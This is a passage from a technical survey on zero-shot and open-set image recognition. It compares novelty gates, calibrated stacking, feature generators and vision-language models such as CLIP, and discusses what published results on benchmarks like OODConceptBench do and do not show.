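The second, called LoOP (for Local Outlier Probability), measures how isolated a picture is compared with its neighbours. Let $d(f)$ be the root-mean-square distance from the picture's position $f$ to its 20 nearest training pictures. The outlier factor is

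$$\text{lof}(f) = \frac{d(f)}{\text{average of } d \text{ over the 20 neighbours}} - 1$$

A picture that is 50% more isolated than its neighbours has a factor of 0.5. The detector divides this by three times the typical size of the factor in the training data, then converts the result into a probability with the error function. If the typical size is 0.2, the probability that the picture is an outlier is $\text{erf}(0.5/0.6)$, or about 0.76.

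If the gate classifies a picture as known, a softmax classifier labels it using the original 12,800 features. Otherwise, the system picks the new class whose word vector is nearest. With LoOP, it can also weight the two classifiers' predictions by the outlier probability.

Socher and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, with eight classes known and two new. When cats and trucks were new, the softmax classifier named 82.5% of known-class pictures correctly, and choosing the nearest word vector was right for about 90% of cats and trucks. Those figures apply only if every picture has first been correctly sorted as known or new. When the Gaussian detector was set to give 70% accuracy on known classes, accuracy on new classes was only 15% to 30%. LoOP kept known-class accuracy high but classified most new pictures as known, because many of them lay among the known ones in word space.

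The paper reports an overall accuracy of 74.25% with the Gaussian detector and 65.31% with LoOP, compared with 45.25% for a method based on 25 attributes. Its discussion of the accuracy curves contradicts these figures by stating that LoOP has the better overall accuracy. We can't learn much about the gate from either ranking, because eight of the ten classes were known. A system that treated every picture as belonging to a known class would already be right 66% of the time (80% of 82.5%).

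A smaller experiment gives better evidence that word vectors helped. Socher and colleagues took the 100 pictures that the Gaussian detector rated most likely to be outliers. When the detector ran in word space, 12 of them came from known classes, but when it ran on the original features, 78 did, close to the 80 expected from random choice.

### Calibrated stacking as a novelty threshold

Calibrated stacking, Chao and colleagues' rule of subtracting a constant $\gamma$ from all known-class scores, has no separate gate. If $f_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$, the rule picks the class

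$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c} \; \big( f_c(x) - \gamma \, \mathbb{1}[c \in \text{known}] \big)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c \in \text{known}]$ is 1 for known classes and 0 for new ones. Suppose the highest-scoring known class for a picture is "horse" at 0.62, and the highest-scoring new class is "zebra" at 0.55. Without the constant, the classifier chooses "horse". A constant of 0.1 lowers the score for "horse" to 0.52, so the classifier chooses "zebra" instead.

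This rule is equivalent to a gate. Let $s$ be the best known-class score and $u$ the best new-class score. Subtracting the same constant from every known class does not change their order, so only $s - \gamma$ and $u$ can win. A new class wins when

$$u > s - \gamma, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad u - s > -\gamma$$

The difference $u - s$ is therefore a novelty score with a threshold of $-\gamma$. In the example, it is 0.55 − 0.62 = −0.07, which is above −0.1, so the picture counts as new. Applying this threshold first and then choosing the highest-scoring class within the selected group gives each picture the label that calibrated stacking would give it.

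The equivalence holds only when the system returns a single label. Suppose a user wants the two best answers, and the scores are 0.55 for "zebra", 0.52 for "horse", 0.50 for "dog" and 0.30 for "okapi". Calibrated stacking returns "zebra" and "horse". A gate that has classified the picture as new returns the two best new classes, which here are "zebra" and "okapi". If the picture shows a horse, only the first list contains the right answer.

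Chao and colleagues also interpret the constant as a prior belief about how likely new classes are. A camera on a savannah would then need a larger constant than one in a stable. They chose settings without using pictures of new classes, by dividing the known classes into five groups and treating each group in turn as if it were new.

They compared calibrated stacking with Socher and colleagues' two detectors, using the same zero-shot models to name the classes. On Animals with Attributes, the best model's area under the seen-unseen curve was 0.583 with calibrated stacking, 0.424 with the Gaussian detector and 0.373 with LoOP. On birds, the figures were 0.356, 0.199 and 0.224, in the same order. Calibrated stacking scored highest with all five models on both datasets.

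Calibrated stacking is itself a novelty threshold, so this result shows which novelty score works better, not that gates are a bad idea. Chao and colleagues suggest that the two detectors do worse because they model the known classes as a whole and may lose the differences between them. The detectors also don't measure how well a picture matches the descriptions of new classes, which $u - s$ depends on directly.

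### The evidence from new-class descriptions

Kwon and AlRegib's results let us measure what the descriptions add. Their network maps pictures and descriptions into a common space, where a picture of a known class should lie close to the description of that class. They computed the AUROC for three novelty scores, which the table gives in percent for pictures of birds, scenes (such as rooms and landscapes), and animals.

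| Novelty score | Birds | Scenes | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest known-class description | 51.1 | 54.6 | 65.0 |
| Closeness to the nearest new-class description | 59.6 | 52.0 | 51.6 |
| Both combined | 84.2 | 77.4 | 91.7 |

Each distance alone is a poor novelty score, but together they work well. One likely reason is that some pictures, such as blurred ones, are far from every description. Suppose a clear photograph of a zebra is at distance 2 from "horse" and 1 from "zebra", while a blurred photograph of a horse is at distance 3 from "horse" and 4 from "zebra". The distance to "horse" alone makes the horse seem more novel than the zebra. Subtracting the distance to "zebra" corrects this, because the horse then scores −1 and the zebra 1. The descriptions thus provide the comparison with new classes that Bayes' rule requires.

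Kwon and AlRegib present their system as a separate gate, which they say avoids comparing new-class scores with the biased scores for known classes. In its simplest form, the gate classifies a picture as new when

$$\frac{e^{d_{\text{known}}}}{e^{d_{\text{new}}}} > \tau, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad d_{\text{known}} - d_{\text{new}} > \ln \tau$$

where $d_{\text{known}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are the distances to the nearest known-class and new-class descriptions. If the system then names the picture by its nearest description within the chosen group, the result is calibrated stacking, with negative distance as the score and $-\ln\tau$ as the constant. The comparison between known and new classes still takes place, but inside the gate.

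In their main result, the gate raised the harmonic mean on animals from 37.2% to 64.0% with nearest-description classifiers. But the system without a gate had no constant either, so the gain shows the value of a well-chosen threshold, not of a separate component. Wu and colleagues use a similar rule, which they call "parametric novelty detection". It classifies a picture as new when the best known-class score is less than a multiple of the best new-class score. With a multiple of 1.2, a picture with scores of 0.62 and 0.55 counts as new, because 0.62 is less than 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66.

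One practical advantage of a separate gate is that an engineer can freely choose the classifiers behind it. When Kwon and AlRegib replaced the nearest-description classifier for known classes with one trained directly on pictures of those classes, known-class accuracy on scenes rose from 29.8% to 35.7% and new-class accuracy stayed the same. If all classes were scored on one shared scale, the engineer could not simply swap in a better classifier for horses and dogs, because its scores might not be comparable with the score for "zebra".

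### Generating features for new classes

Another approach removes the imbalance before training the final classifier. In *Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) used descriptions of new classes to generate artificial training examples. Their method, *f-CLSWGAN*, generates the 2,048 features that a standard image network computes from a picture, instead of the picture itself, because they had found that images from the generators of the time were not good enough for training a classifier.

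The method trains two networks against each other on known classes. The generator $G$ takes a class description $c$ and some random noise, and returns a list of features $\tilde{x}$. The critic $D$ receives a list of features with a description, and learns to give higher values to real features than to generated ones. The full objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; E[D(x,c)] - E[D(\tilde{x},c)] - \lambda P + \beta L_{\text{CLS}}$$

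The penalty $P$ keeps the critic's output from changing too steeply. $L_{\text{CLS}}$ is the classification loss on the generated features, computed with a classifier already trained on real ones. This loss pushes the generator to produce features that are useful for classification as well as realistic.

After this training, the engineer can generate as many artificial zebra features as she likes by giving the generator the description of a zebra and new noise each time. She does the same for every other new class, then trains an ordinary softmax classifier on the real features of known classes and the generated features of new ones. The generated zebra features serve as negative examples for "horse". The system needs no gate or constant at test time, but the boundary between known and new classes depends on how realistic the generated features are.

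On Animals with Attributes, the softmax classifier's accuracy was 57.9% on new classes and 61.4% on known ones, a harmonic mean of 59.6%. Without generated features, ALE, which learns a weighted comparison like the one above, reached 16.8% on new classes and 76.1% on known ones, a harmonic mean of 27.5%. Adding generated features to ALE's training changed these accuracies to 47.6% and 57.2% and raised the harmonic mean to 52.0%.

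Part of this improvement comes from moving answers from known to new classes, which a constant can also do. On animals, f-CLSWGAN has a harmonic mean of 59.6% and ESZSL, another weighted comparison, has 12.1%, but ESZSL was given no constant. Atzmon and Chechik later varied the constant for both methods, and the areas under the seen-unseen curves were close, at 0.461 and 0.398. The areas were also close on birds, at 0.345 and 0.302. On a dataset of flowers, however, f-CLSWGAN reached 0.531 and ESZSL only 0.257, so generated features can do much more than shift the threshold.

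*A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (2020) lists about ten later generators of this type and notes that they often suffer from mode collapse, where a generator returns nearly the same output for different noise. A collapsed generator might produce a thousand near-copies of one zebra, and the classifier would learn too narrow a region for the class.

### COSMO

Atzmon and Chechik's system, *COSMO* (short for "adaptive confidence smoothing"), uses a separate gate to weight an ordinary classifier against a zero-shot one. In the main results, the zero-shot classifier was LAGO, their earlier model, which groups related attributes.

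1. The engineer sets aside some known classes as stand-ins for new ones. In Animals with Attributes, 27 classes serve for training and 13 as stand-ins, and the ten real new classes remain for the test.
2. She trains the ordinary classifier on the 27 classes and gives the zero-shot classifier the descriptions of the 13. She then runs both on pictures of all 40 and records their softmax values.
3. She trains the gate to tell known classes from stand-ins using these values. The gate receives only the few highest values from each classifier, in descending order and without class names, so it can't learn that a particular animal counts as new. It has just 10 to 50 weights.
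4. She retrains the two classifiers on all 40 known classes and leaves the gate as it is.
5. For each test picture, the gate estimates the probability that the class is known. The system uses this estimate first to smooth the two classifiers' outputs and then to combine them in a weighted sum.

The smoothing step corrects for overconfidence. The zero-shot classifier must choose among new classes even when the picture shows a horse, and it may confidently pick the wrong animal. If $g$ is the gate's probability that the class is new and there are $N$ new classes, the basic form of the smoothed output is

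$$p'(y \mid x, \text{new}) = g \, p(y \mid x, \text{new}) + (1-g)\,\frac{1}{N}$$

The less likely the picture is to show a new class, the closer this output comes to equal probabilities. The same adjustment applies to the known-class output, with $1-g$ in place of $g$.

Suppose a picture shows a horse. The ordinary classifier gives "horse" 0.5, the zero-shot classifier gives "zebra" 0.9, and the gate puts the probability of a known class at 0.6. Without smoothing, the system wrongly outputs "zebra", which scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 against 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for "horse". With 40 known and 10 new classes, smoothing reduces "zebra" from 0.9 to 0.42 and "horse" from 0.5 to 0.31. The system then correctly outputs "horse", with a weighted value of 0.186 against 0.168 for "zebra". Smoothing changes the balance between the two classifiers, but it never changes the order of classes within either one.

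Atzmon and Chechik trained the gate and the classifiers separately because the gate needs classes that the ordinary classifier has never trained on. When they trained all the parts together on birds and withheld the stand-in classes from the ordinary classifier, the harmonic mean fell from 50.2% to 26.3%.

The following table shows harmonic means in percent on the real new classes. All rows use LAGO for the new classes. The "simple" gates use only the highest softmax value of the ordinary classifier. A hard gate picks one classifier, and a soft gate combines both.

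| System | Animals | Scenes | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAGO alone | 33.7 | 23.9 | 35.6 |
| Calibrated stacking | 54.5 | 31.9 | 47.9 |
| Simple hard gate | 58.3 | 35.1 | 44.6 |
| Simple soft gate | 57.7 | 37.3 | 46.8 |
| Trained gate, no smoothing | 64.3 | 39.7 | 49.1 |
| COSMO (trained gate and smoothing) | 63.6 | 41.0 | 50.2 |

COSMO beat calibrated stacking on all three datasets, by 9.1 points on animals and scenes and 2.3 on birds. Even the simple hard gate beat calibrated stacking on animals and scenes. This seems to contradict the earlier result of Chao and colleagues, but they tested different detectors, used an older division of the animals into known and new classes, and took their features from an older network.

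The comparison also combines the effects of the gate and COSMO's separate classifier, which is better at naming known classes than LAGO is and probably accounts for some of the gain over calibrated stacking. On animals, COSMO named 80.0% of known-class pictures correctly, while LAGO alone named 73.6%, even though LAGO assigned most pictures to known classes. The gain does not depend on one choice of threshold, however. The area under the seen-unseen curve rose from 0.434 to 0.532 on animals and from 0.163 to 0.239 on scenes, but only from 0.343 to 0.357 on birds.

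Kwon and AlRegib's hard gate later reached 65.6% on animals, 41.4% on scenes and 56.4% on birds. They attribute its lead over COSMO to the hard decision, which keeps known-class scores from influencing the choice among new classes. But their system also uses different classifiers, and on birds it used descriptions derived from sentences instead of the 312 attributes. Atzmon and Chechik's table compares two simple gates that differ only in whether the decision is hard or soft. The soft gate did better on scenes and birds and slightly worse on animals.

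COSMO's gate remained its weakest part. Atzmon and Chechik tested several gates on stand-in classes that they had not used to train the gates. The table gives each gate's AUROC in percent, followed by the share of new-class pictures that it accepted as known at the 95% setting.

| Gate | Animals | Scenes | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 86.7 / 67.9 | 60.9 / 92.8 | 74.1 / 82.4 |
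| Trained gate, ordinary classifier only | 88.8 / 56.4 | 61.0 / 92.2 | 74.2 / 80.1 |
| Trained gate, both classifiers | 92.5 / 45.5 | 77.7 / 77.5 | 82.0 / 72.0 |

The best gate still accepted 45.5% of new animals, 77.5% of new scenes and 72.0% of new birds as known. On scenes and birds, training the gate on stand-ins made almost no difference until the gate also received the zero-shot classifier's output. This agrees with Kwon and AlRegib's finding that much of the evidence for novelty comes from the new classes' descriptions.

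Results on stand-in classes also don't reliably predict results on the real new ones. Kwon and AlRegib's gate had an AUROC of 97.0% on stand-in birds but 84.1% on the real new species in the test set. On animals, it did slightly better in the real test than on stand-ins. Atzmon and Chechik had a related problem when they used f-CLSWGAN instead of LAGO with COSMO. On animals, COSMO raised f-CLSWGAN's area under the seen-unseen curve from 0.461 to 0.559, but the harmonic mean fell from 59.6% to 57.5% because the threshold that worked best on stand-ins worked poorly on the real new classes.

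### Classes without a description

None of these systems can reject a picture of a chair. Calibrated stacking and a classifier trained on generated features both label it as an animal. A gate may correctly classify the picture as new, but then passes it to a zero-shot classifier that can only label it "zebra", "okapi" or "tapir".

The gate is also likely to be less reliable for a chair, which has no description, than for a zebra, which has one. The combined distance is a good novelty score for a zebra because a zebra lies closer to its own description than to that of a horse. A chair may lie about equally far from both, leaving only its distance from the known classes to mark it as new. That distance alone had an AUROC of 65.0% on animals and 51.1% on birds. These figures come from described new classes, however, and a chair among birds should be easier to detect than another bird. The standard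 tests contain no undescribed classes, so they can't show how reliably the gate detects them.

Describing every class that might appear makes naming harder because the list of possible answers grows. In Socher and colleagues' experiments, adding random nouns as possible answers hardly affected accuracy on cats and trucks, while adding close relatives such as "kitten" and "rabbit" reduced it. Chao and colleagues tested far more classes, using 1,000 known ImageNet classes and word vectors for the new ones. One of their best models reached an area under the seen-unseen curve of 0.044 with 1,509 closely related new classes, 0.012 with 7,678 and 0.006 with 20,345. Naming errors and novelty errors both contribute to these low values. Vision-language models have since made long lists of class names much more practical.

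Yue, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition*, treat zero-shot learning and open-set recognition as two versions of one problem. A generator such as f-CLSWGAN produces features from a class description and random noise, and they found that these features can resemble neither known nor new classes. The classifier then learns a boundary in the wrong place and classifies too many new-class pictures as known.

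They address this by basing the generated features on the picture under test. They assume that a picture's features depend on both its class and everything else about it, such as the viewpoint. One network estimates everything except the class from the picture, and a generator combines this estimate with any class the engineer chooses. The system can then generate the features the same picture would have if it showed a horse. If it does show a horse, these should be close to its actual features, so a large difference suggests that the picture shows something else.

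For open-set recognition, the system generates one version of the picture for each known class and measures the distance from the original to the closest version. It rejects the picture if that distance is above a threshold, say 2. A photograph of a horse might be 1 away from its horse version and 6 away from its dog version, so the system accepts it and an ordinary classifier names it. A zebra might be 4 away from its horse version and 9 away from its dog version, so the system rejects it without needing a description of zebras.

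In generalised zero-shot learning, the system instead generates versions of the picture from the new classes' descriptions. It trains a classifier on these and on the real features of known classes, then averages the highest few probabilities among the known classes and, separately, among the new ones. An ordinary classifier names the picture if the known classes have the higher average, and a zero-shot classifier names it if the new classes do.

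The method depends on separating class from everything else. If the estimate of a zebra picture's viewpoint also contains its stripes, the horse version will have stripes too. It will then be close to the original, and the system will accept the zebra as a horse. Yue and colleagues prove that the generated features are realistic if and only if the two parts are properly separated, and they add training losses to encourage this. They call the quality of the separation the key bottleneck. They also report that the method reduces the imbalance between known and new classes and can serve as a gate for existing systems.

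The two procedures share a generator but solve separate tasks. Yue and colleagues describe zero-shot learning as a closed environment, because the system is given the full set of new classes in advance. Their zero-shot procedure would therefore also give a chair the name of an animal, and their open-set procedure would reject a zebra even if someone had described it. An engineer could in principle generate a version of the picture for every known class and every described new class, and reject the picture only if no version was close to it. The system could then name the zebra and reject the chair, but it would again depend on a distance threshold, which she would have to set without examples of undescribed classes.

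## The view that broad image-text training makes most new classes recognisable

The systems in the last section learn what descriptions mean from a few dozen or a few hundred known classes, and they can name a zebra only if an engineer has described it. Since 2021, researchers have trained networks on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, which cover far more classes than any engineer would list. On one view, this makes new classes a much smaller problem, because few things that appear in front of a camera are missing from such a collection, and an engineer can add another class to the classifier just by typing its name.

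### Classifying with written names

Radford and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. The two networks were trained together on 400 million pictures with captions. At each step, the training program computes how similar every picture in a batch is to every caption in the batch, then adjusts both networks so that each picture becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the others.

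To build a classifier, the engineer puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a horse" and runs the phrases through the text network. The similarity $s_k$ between a picture and name $k$ is the cosine of the angle between their two lists of numbers. Softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is called the temperature. In CLIP it is about 0.01, so a small difference in similarity becomes a large difference in probability.

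Suppose the names are "horse", "dog" and "cat", and a photograph of a zebra has similarities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.19 to them. Dividing by 0.01 gives 25, 20 and 19, and the probability of "horse" is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-5} + e^{-6}} \approx 0.991$$

Now the engineer adds "zebra" to the list. The photograph's similarity to "zebra" is 0.30, which gives "zebra" 99.3% and drops "horse" to 0.7%. She has not collected any pictures or retrained anything.

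This also removes an imbalance in earlier zero-shot methods, which had pictures of only the known animals and so mistook new animals for known ones. CLIP learns about both horses and zebras from captions, and its scores for the two names are on the same scale, so the engineer needs neither a gate nor a constant to subtract.

The accuracy of these models also supports this view. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the test pictures of 625 ImageNet classes by hand because the original labels contain many errors. On the corrected labels, the best classifier trained on ImageNet reached 90.0% accuracy, and SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP that received only the class names, reached 87.1%. An engineer who does without labelled training pictures therefore loses about three percentage points on common classes, but can change the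 list of classes at any time.

### The list of names as a closed set

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, reply that these models still assume a closed set. A vision-language model assumes that every input belongs to a class on its list of names, just as an ordinary classifier assumes that every input belongs to a class from training. Before the engineer added "zebra" to the list, the model labelled the zebra a horse with 99% probability. The pictures of zebras in its training data made no difference, because softmax divided all the probability among the three names listed.

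Miller and colleagues tested six such classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Each model classified every picture twice, once with all thousand class names to choose from and once with the correct name removed. Every answer in the second run counts as an open-set error. A good novelty score should separate these 50,000 errors from the correct answers in the first run.

They also tried a simple remedy, which was to add 2,500 random strings such as "braxl" to the list and reject any picture that matched one of them best. In the table, "share correct" is the percentage of accepted answers that are correct when the threshold on the softmax value keeps 95% of the correct answers. (SigLIP uses a similar function in place of softmax.)

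| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | Share correct (%) | Accuracy with random strings (%) | Errors left of 50,000 | Share correct with random strings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1 | 79.7 | 46.2 | 57.3 | 35,092 | 49.8 |
| ALIGN | 65.2 | 81.0 | 48.1 | 61.2 | 37,738 | 49.5 |
| CoCa | 63.4 | 79.0 | 46.0 | 58.2 | 34,360 | 50.9 |
| ImageBind | 76.8 | 82.8 | 52.8 | 68.4 | 22,872 | 66.1 |
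| SigLIP | 75.7 | 81.0 | 52.1 | 69.0 | 26,110 | 60.2 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5 | 83.9 | 54.7 | 69.1 | 21,230 | 68.2 |

Without the random strings, about half of the accepted answers were wrong. The figures for CLIP imply that a threshold keeping 95% of the correct answers also lets through about 69% of the open-set errors. When Miller and colleagues set a threshold strict enough that 95% of accepted answers were correct, every model had to reject more than 88% of its correct answers.

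The test is harsh because ImageNet contains over a hundred breeds of dog, so removing one breed from the list leaves many names that fit almost as well. That is a fair test of similar new classes, but a user's new inputs may be easier. The test is probably also unfair because of errors in its labels, which Miller and colleagues acknowledge their method assumes are accurate. In the pictures that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, about 38% show objects from more than one ImageNet class, and another 6% belong to a single class other than the official one. For these 44%, a correct name stays on the list after the official name is removed. If a picture shows a person in a T-shirt and sunglasses, and "sunglasses" has been removed, a model that answers "T-shirt" is right, but the test counts an error. The real error rates are therefore lower than the table suggests, though over half of the relabelled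 pictures still have no correct name on the list.

The six models also come from 2021 to 2023. The more accurate ones tended to be better at rejecting new classes, as Vaze and colleagues had found for ordinary networks. A more accurate recent model such as SigLIP 2 should therefore do better on this test. The same pattern did not hold for object detectors, which find each object in a picture and draw a box around it. Of the seven detectors that Miller and colleagues tested on everyday photographs, ViLD was the best at finding listed objects and the worst at rejecting unlisted ones. At a threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at most 22% of any detector's reported objects were correct, even though most of the detectors already had a "background" entry for unlisted objects.

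Putting every noun in the dictionary on the list would probably not solve the problem. Miller and colleagues lengthened ImageNet's list with related classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree. They chose classes that shared a grandparent with an ImageNet class but not a parent, so the additions were not near-synonyms. As the list grew, the models named fewer pictures correctly and also became worse at separating correct answers from open-set errors. Every extra name is another chance for a wrong answer to score highest. For example, if "okapi" is on the list, a model may mislabel a horse photographed from an odd angle because the picture matches "okapi" slightly better than "horse".

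### Detectors that use class names

A vision-language model can compare a picture with words other than class names. Several novelty detectors use this ability, and they make different assumptions about unknown classes.

*Maximum concept matching*, which Ming and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses only the names of the known classes. As in the older baseline, an input counts as more novel when its highest softmax value is lower, but the temperature is much higher, typically 1. Suppose the known classes are "horse", "pony", "dog" and "cat". A photograph of a horse has similarities of 0.30, 0.295, 0.20 and 0.19 to these names, and a photograph of a zebra has 0.25, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.19. At a temperature of 0.01, the highest value is 62% for the horse, because "pony" takes most of the rest, and 73% for the zebra, so the horse wrongly seems more novel. At a temperature of 1, the values are 26.3%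 for the horse and 25.8% for the zebra, so the zebra correctly seems more novel.

The reason is that with $K$ names and a temperature of 1, the highest softmax value is approximately

$$\frac{1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{K}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over the list. The score therefore measures how far the best match stands out from the average, and a close runner-up matters little. The method assumes that a picture from an unknown class matches no known name unusually well. For a chair this is plausible, but a zebra may match "horse" nearly as well as some horses do.

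Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, instead train a text generator to produce words for a picture from CLIP's picture features, then add those words to the list of known names. The novelty score is the total probability of the generated words. For the zebra, the generator might propose "zebra", which would take nearly all the probability from "horse". This works only if the generator can produce a word that fits the new object, and it can also cause false alarms. If the list contains "horse" but not "pony", and the generator proposes "pony" for a picture of a horse, "pony" gets 38% of the probability at the similarities above.

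*NegLabel*, by Jiang and colleagues (2024), prepares the extra words beforehand. It searches a large vocabulary for thousands of words that are far in meaning from the known class names and uses them as negative labels. If the known names have similarities $s_i$ to a picture and the negative words have similarities $n_j$, the score for being known is

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_j e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

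A chair might have similarities of 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17 to "horse", "dog" and "cat", and 0.27 to the negative word "furniture". Its score is then about 0.02%, and the detector rejects it. The most useful negative words for the zebra would be "okapi" or "donkey", but the search will tend to leave them out because they are close to "horse". If the best remaining negative word has a similarity of only 0.22, the zebra's score is still 95% (ignoring the weaker matches). Including the close words would help with zebras, but some horses would then match "donkey". NegLabel therefore relies on the unknown being far enough from the known classes for a distant word to describe it.

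The random strings used by Miller and colleagues are a crude version of the same idea. For LanguageBind, the figures in the table imply that adding the strings avoided about 15,600 open-set errors but lost about 4,500 correct answers, with the threshold set in each case to keep 95% of the correct answers that remained. CLIP gained much less. Miller and colleagues found that for some models the strings mostly removed low-confidence errors, which a threshold would have rejected anyway.

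Most of these papers use a test in which the known classes are ImageNet's 1,000 and the new pictures come from four other datasets of plants, animals, scenes and textures. On this test, Ming and colleagues reported an average AUROC of about 91%, and Jiang and colleagues about 94%. Most of the new pictures differ from the known classes more than one dog breed differs from another, so these results don't contradict the roughly 80% in Miller and colleagues' test. Researchers are still trying to improve the choice of words. *InterNeg*, which Xu and colleagues published in 2026, selects negative words to be consistent with the picture-text distances that the model uses for classification. Better selection can improve the score, but it still requires guessing which words the unknown classes will resemble.

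### What "unseen" means after web-scale training

In the older zero-shot tests, researchers could check that an unseen class had no pictures in the training data. They can't easily do this for the 400 million web pictures used to train CLIP, and CLIP probably learned to recognise zebras from many of them.

Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched five training collections for the classes in common zero-shot tests and counted how often each class appeared in both a picture and its caption. Across 34 models, accuracy on a class rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of this count. If ten times as many pictures added 10 points of accuracy, for example, raising a class from 50% to 80% would take a thousand times as many. The relation persisted when they controlled for the similarity between training and test pictures.

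This result weakens the claim that such models generalise to new classes, but much of the practical case for using them still holds. An engineer who needs to recognise zebras doesn't care whether the model generalised or was trained on many zebra images. The result does give her reason to expect less on rare classes. A model that reaches 87% on ImageNet may do badly on an uncommon species or a product that appeared last month, and these are the inputs most likely to be new to her as well.

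In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) later tested CLIP on pictures combining objects that never occurred together in its training data. They could predict its performance from how often each object had occurred separately. A picture of a zebra beside a piano could therefore be easy even if no training picture contained both. This is a reason to be less pessimistic about unusual scenes, but not about objects that are themselves rare.

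The imbalance between known and new classes can also return after the original training. Engineers often adapt a vision-language model to their own unlabelled pictures by having it label them and training it on its most confident labels. In *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this process when the list of class names is incomplete. For example, researchers might adapt a model to wildlife pictures with a list that covers only the species they are monitoring. The model then gives other species names from the list and trains on these wrong labels. When the researchers later add the missing names, the model still tends to choose the old ones.

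Qin and colleagues reduce this bias by grouping the unlabelled pictures into twice as many clusters as there are names, then treating the clusters as unnamed classes during training. On a dataset of textures, this raised accuracy on the omitted classes by 10 points over the best earlier adaptation method. Because of the bias, new classes can be added to the list less reliably after a model has been adapted with a shorter list than they can with the original model.

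A name can also be a poor description of a class that the model knows. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LV-OSD*, give the example of "bat", which may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and point out that some objects have names that are hard to find or to express. They let the user supply example pictures in place of a name or alongside it. (They call their task open-set detection because the user can add new classes. Miller and colleagues use the same term for objects that are missing from the user's list, so results under this heading are not always comparable.)

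Knoop, Samuelson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Coastal Environments*, found evidence that the wording of a class name can cause poor recognition. They labelled more than a thousand photographs taken from a small vessel off Oahu, Hawaii, and tested seven models on classes that included piers, wharves and artificial shores. The models were worse at locating these coastal classes from their names than at locating cars, people or sky. But when they gave models a marked region and asked for similar regions in other pictures, without words, the models did about as well on coastal classes as on ordinary ones. Changing the words substantially improved recognition of several coastal classes. Low similarity between an image and a class name can thus mean that the name is bad, and a detector that treats low similarity as a sign of novelty will then reject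 a familiar object.

### OODConceptBench

If broad training is gradually making most new classes recognisable, newer models should recognise more unusual things than older ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Remains OOD?* with OODConceptBench, a collection of 30,752 pictures, each paired with a short phrase for what it shows. The 560 phrases fall into seven categories, including things affected by the passage of time, fictional things, things specific to a culture, fine-grained textures, and pictures in which written words conflict with what is visible. To keep the benchmark unusual, they used a CLIP model from 2021 to remove pictures close to common ImageNet classes. The full set is called L1, and a harder subset, L2, contains the 14,285 pictures that the same CLIP model matched poorly to their phrases.

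They tested 37 vision-language models. A model "recognises" a picture if the picture's similarity to the right phrase exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they took 2,000 ordinary pictures of digits, pets and common objects, recorded each picture's highest similarity to any of the benchmark's phrases, and chose a value that about 5% of the pictures exceed. They did this separately for each model because the similarity scales differ. The threshold is about 0.30 for the original CLIP models and about 0.10 for the SigLIP models.

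| Release year | Models | Recognised in L1 (%) | Recognised in L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9 | 41.1 |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6 | 51.4 |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5 | 52.4 |

The best model on both L1 and L2 was a version of EVA-CLIP from 2023, which scored 79.8% and 59.6%. Luo and colleagues conclude that later models do not necessarily recognise more.

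The yearly averages are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The drop in 2023 comes largely from two small DataComp models, which recognised 1.3% and 25.1% of L1. Without them, the 2023 averages would be 70.0% on L1 and 46.2% on L2, only a few points below 2022. The four models of 2025 are all versions of SigLIP 2, and the three of 2024 are all from another family, DFN, so the last two rows compare designs more than years. Within a family, the newer models did better. SigLIP averaged 66.6% on L1 and 44.9% on L2, and SigLIP 2 averaged 72.5% and 52.4%. The very low L2 figure for 2021 also deserves less weight, because all five models of that year are versions of the original CLIP, and one of them was used to select L2 pictures that were hard to match.

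Recognition on L1 differed widely between categories, averaging 84.1% over all models for fictional things but only 42.9% for things affected by time. That fits the finding on frequency, since recent things have had little time to appear in captions. Between the 2021 and 2025 groups, recognition of L1 pictures rose by 23.8 points for things affected by time but fell by 11.6 points for things specific to a culture. Replacing an old model with a more accurate one may therefore mean losing some classes that the old model recognised.

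Two features of the benchmark limit what it can show about new inputs in use. Slightly more than half of the L1 pictures came from image generators. The benchmark also counts a picture as recognised if its similarity to the right phrase passes a threshold, even if the model matches it better to a wrong phrase. With a threshold of 0.30, a picture with a similarity of 0.31 to the right phrase passes even if its similarity to another phrase is 0.35.

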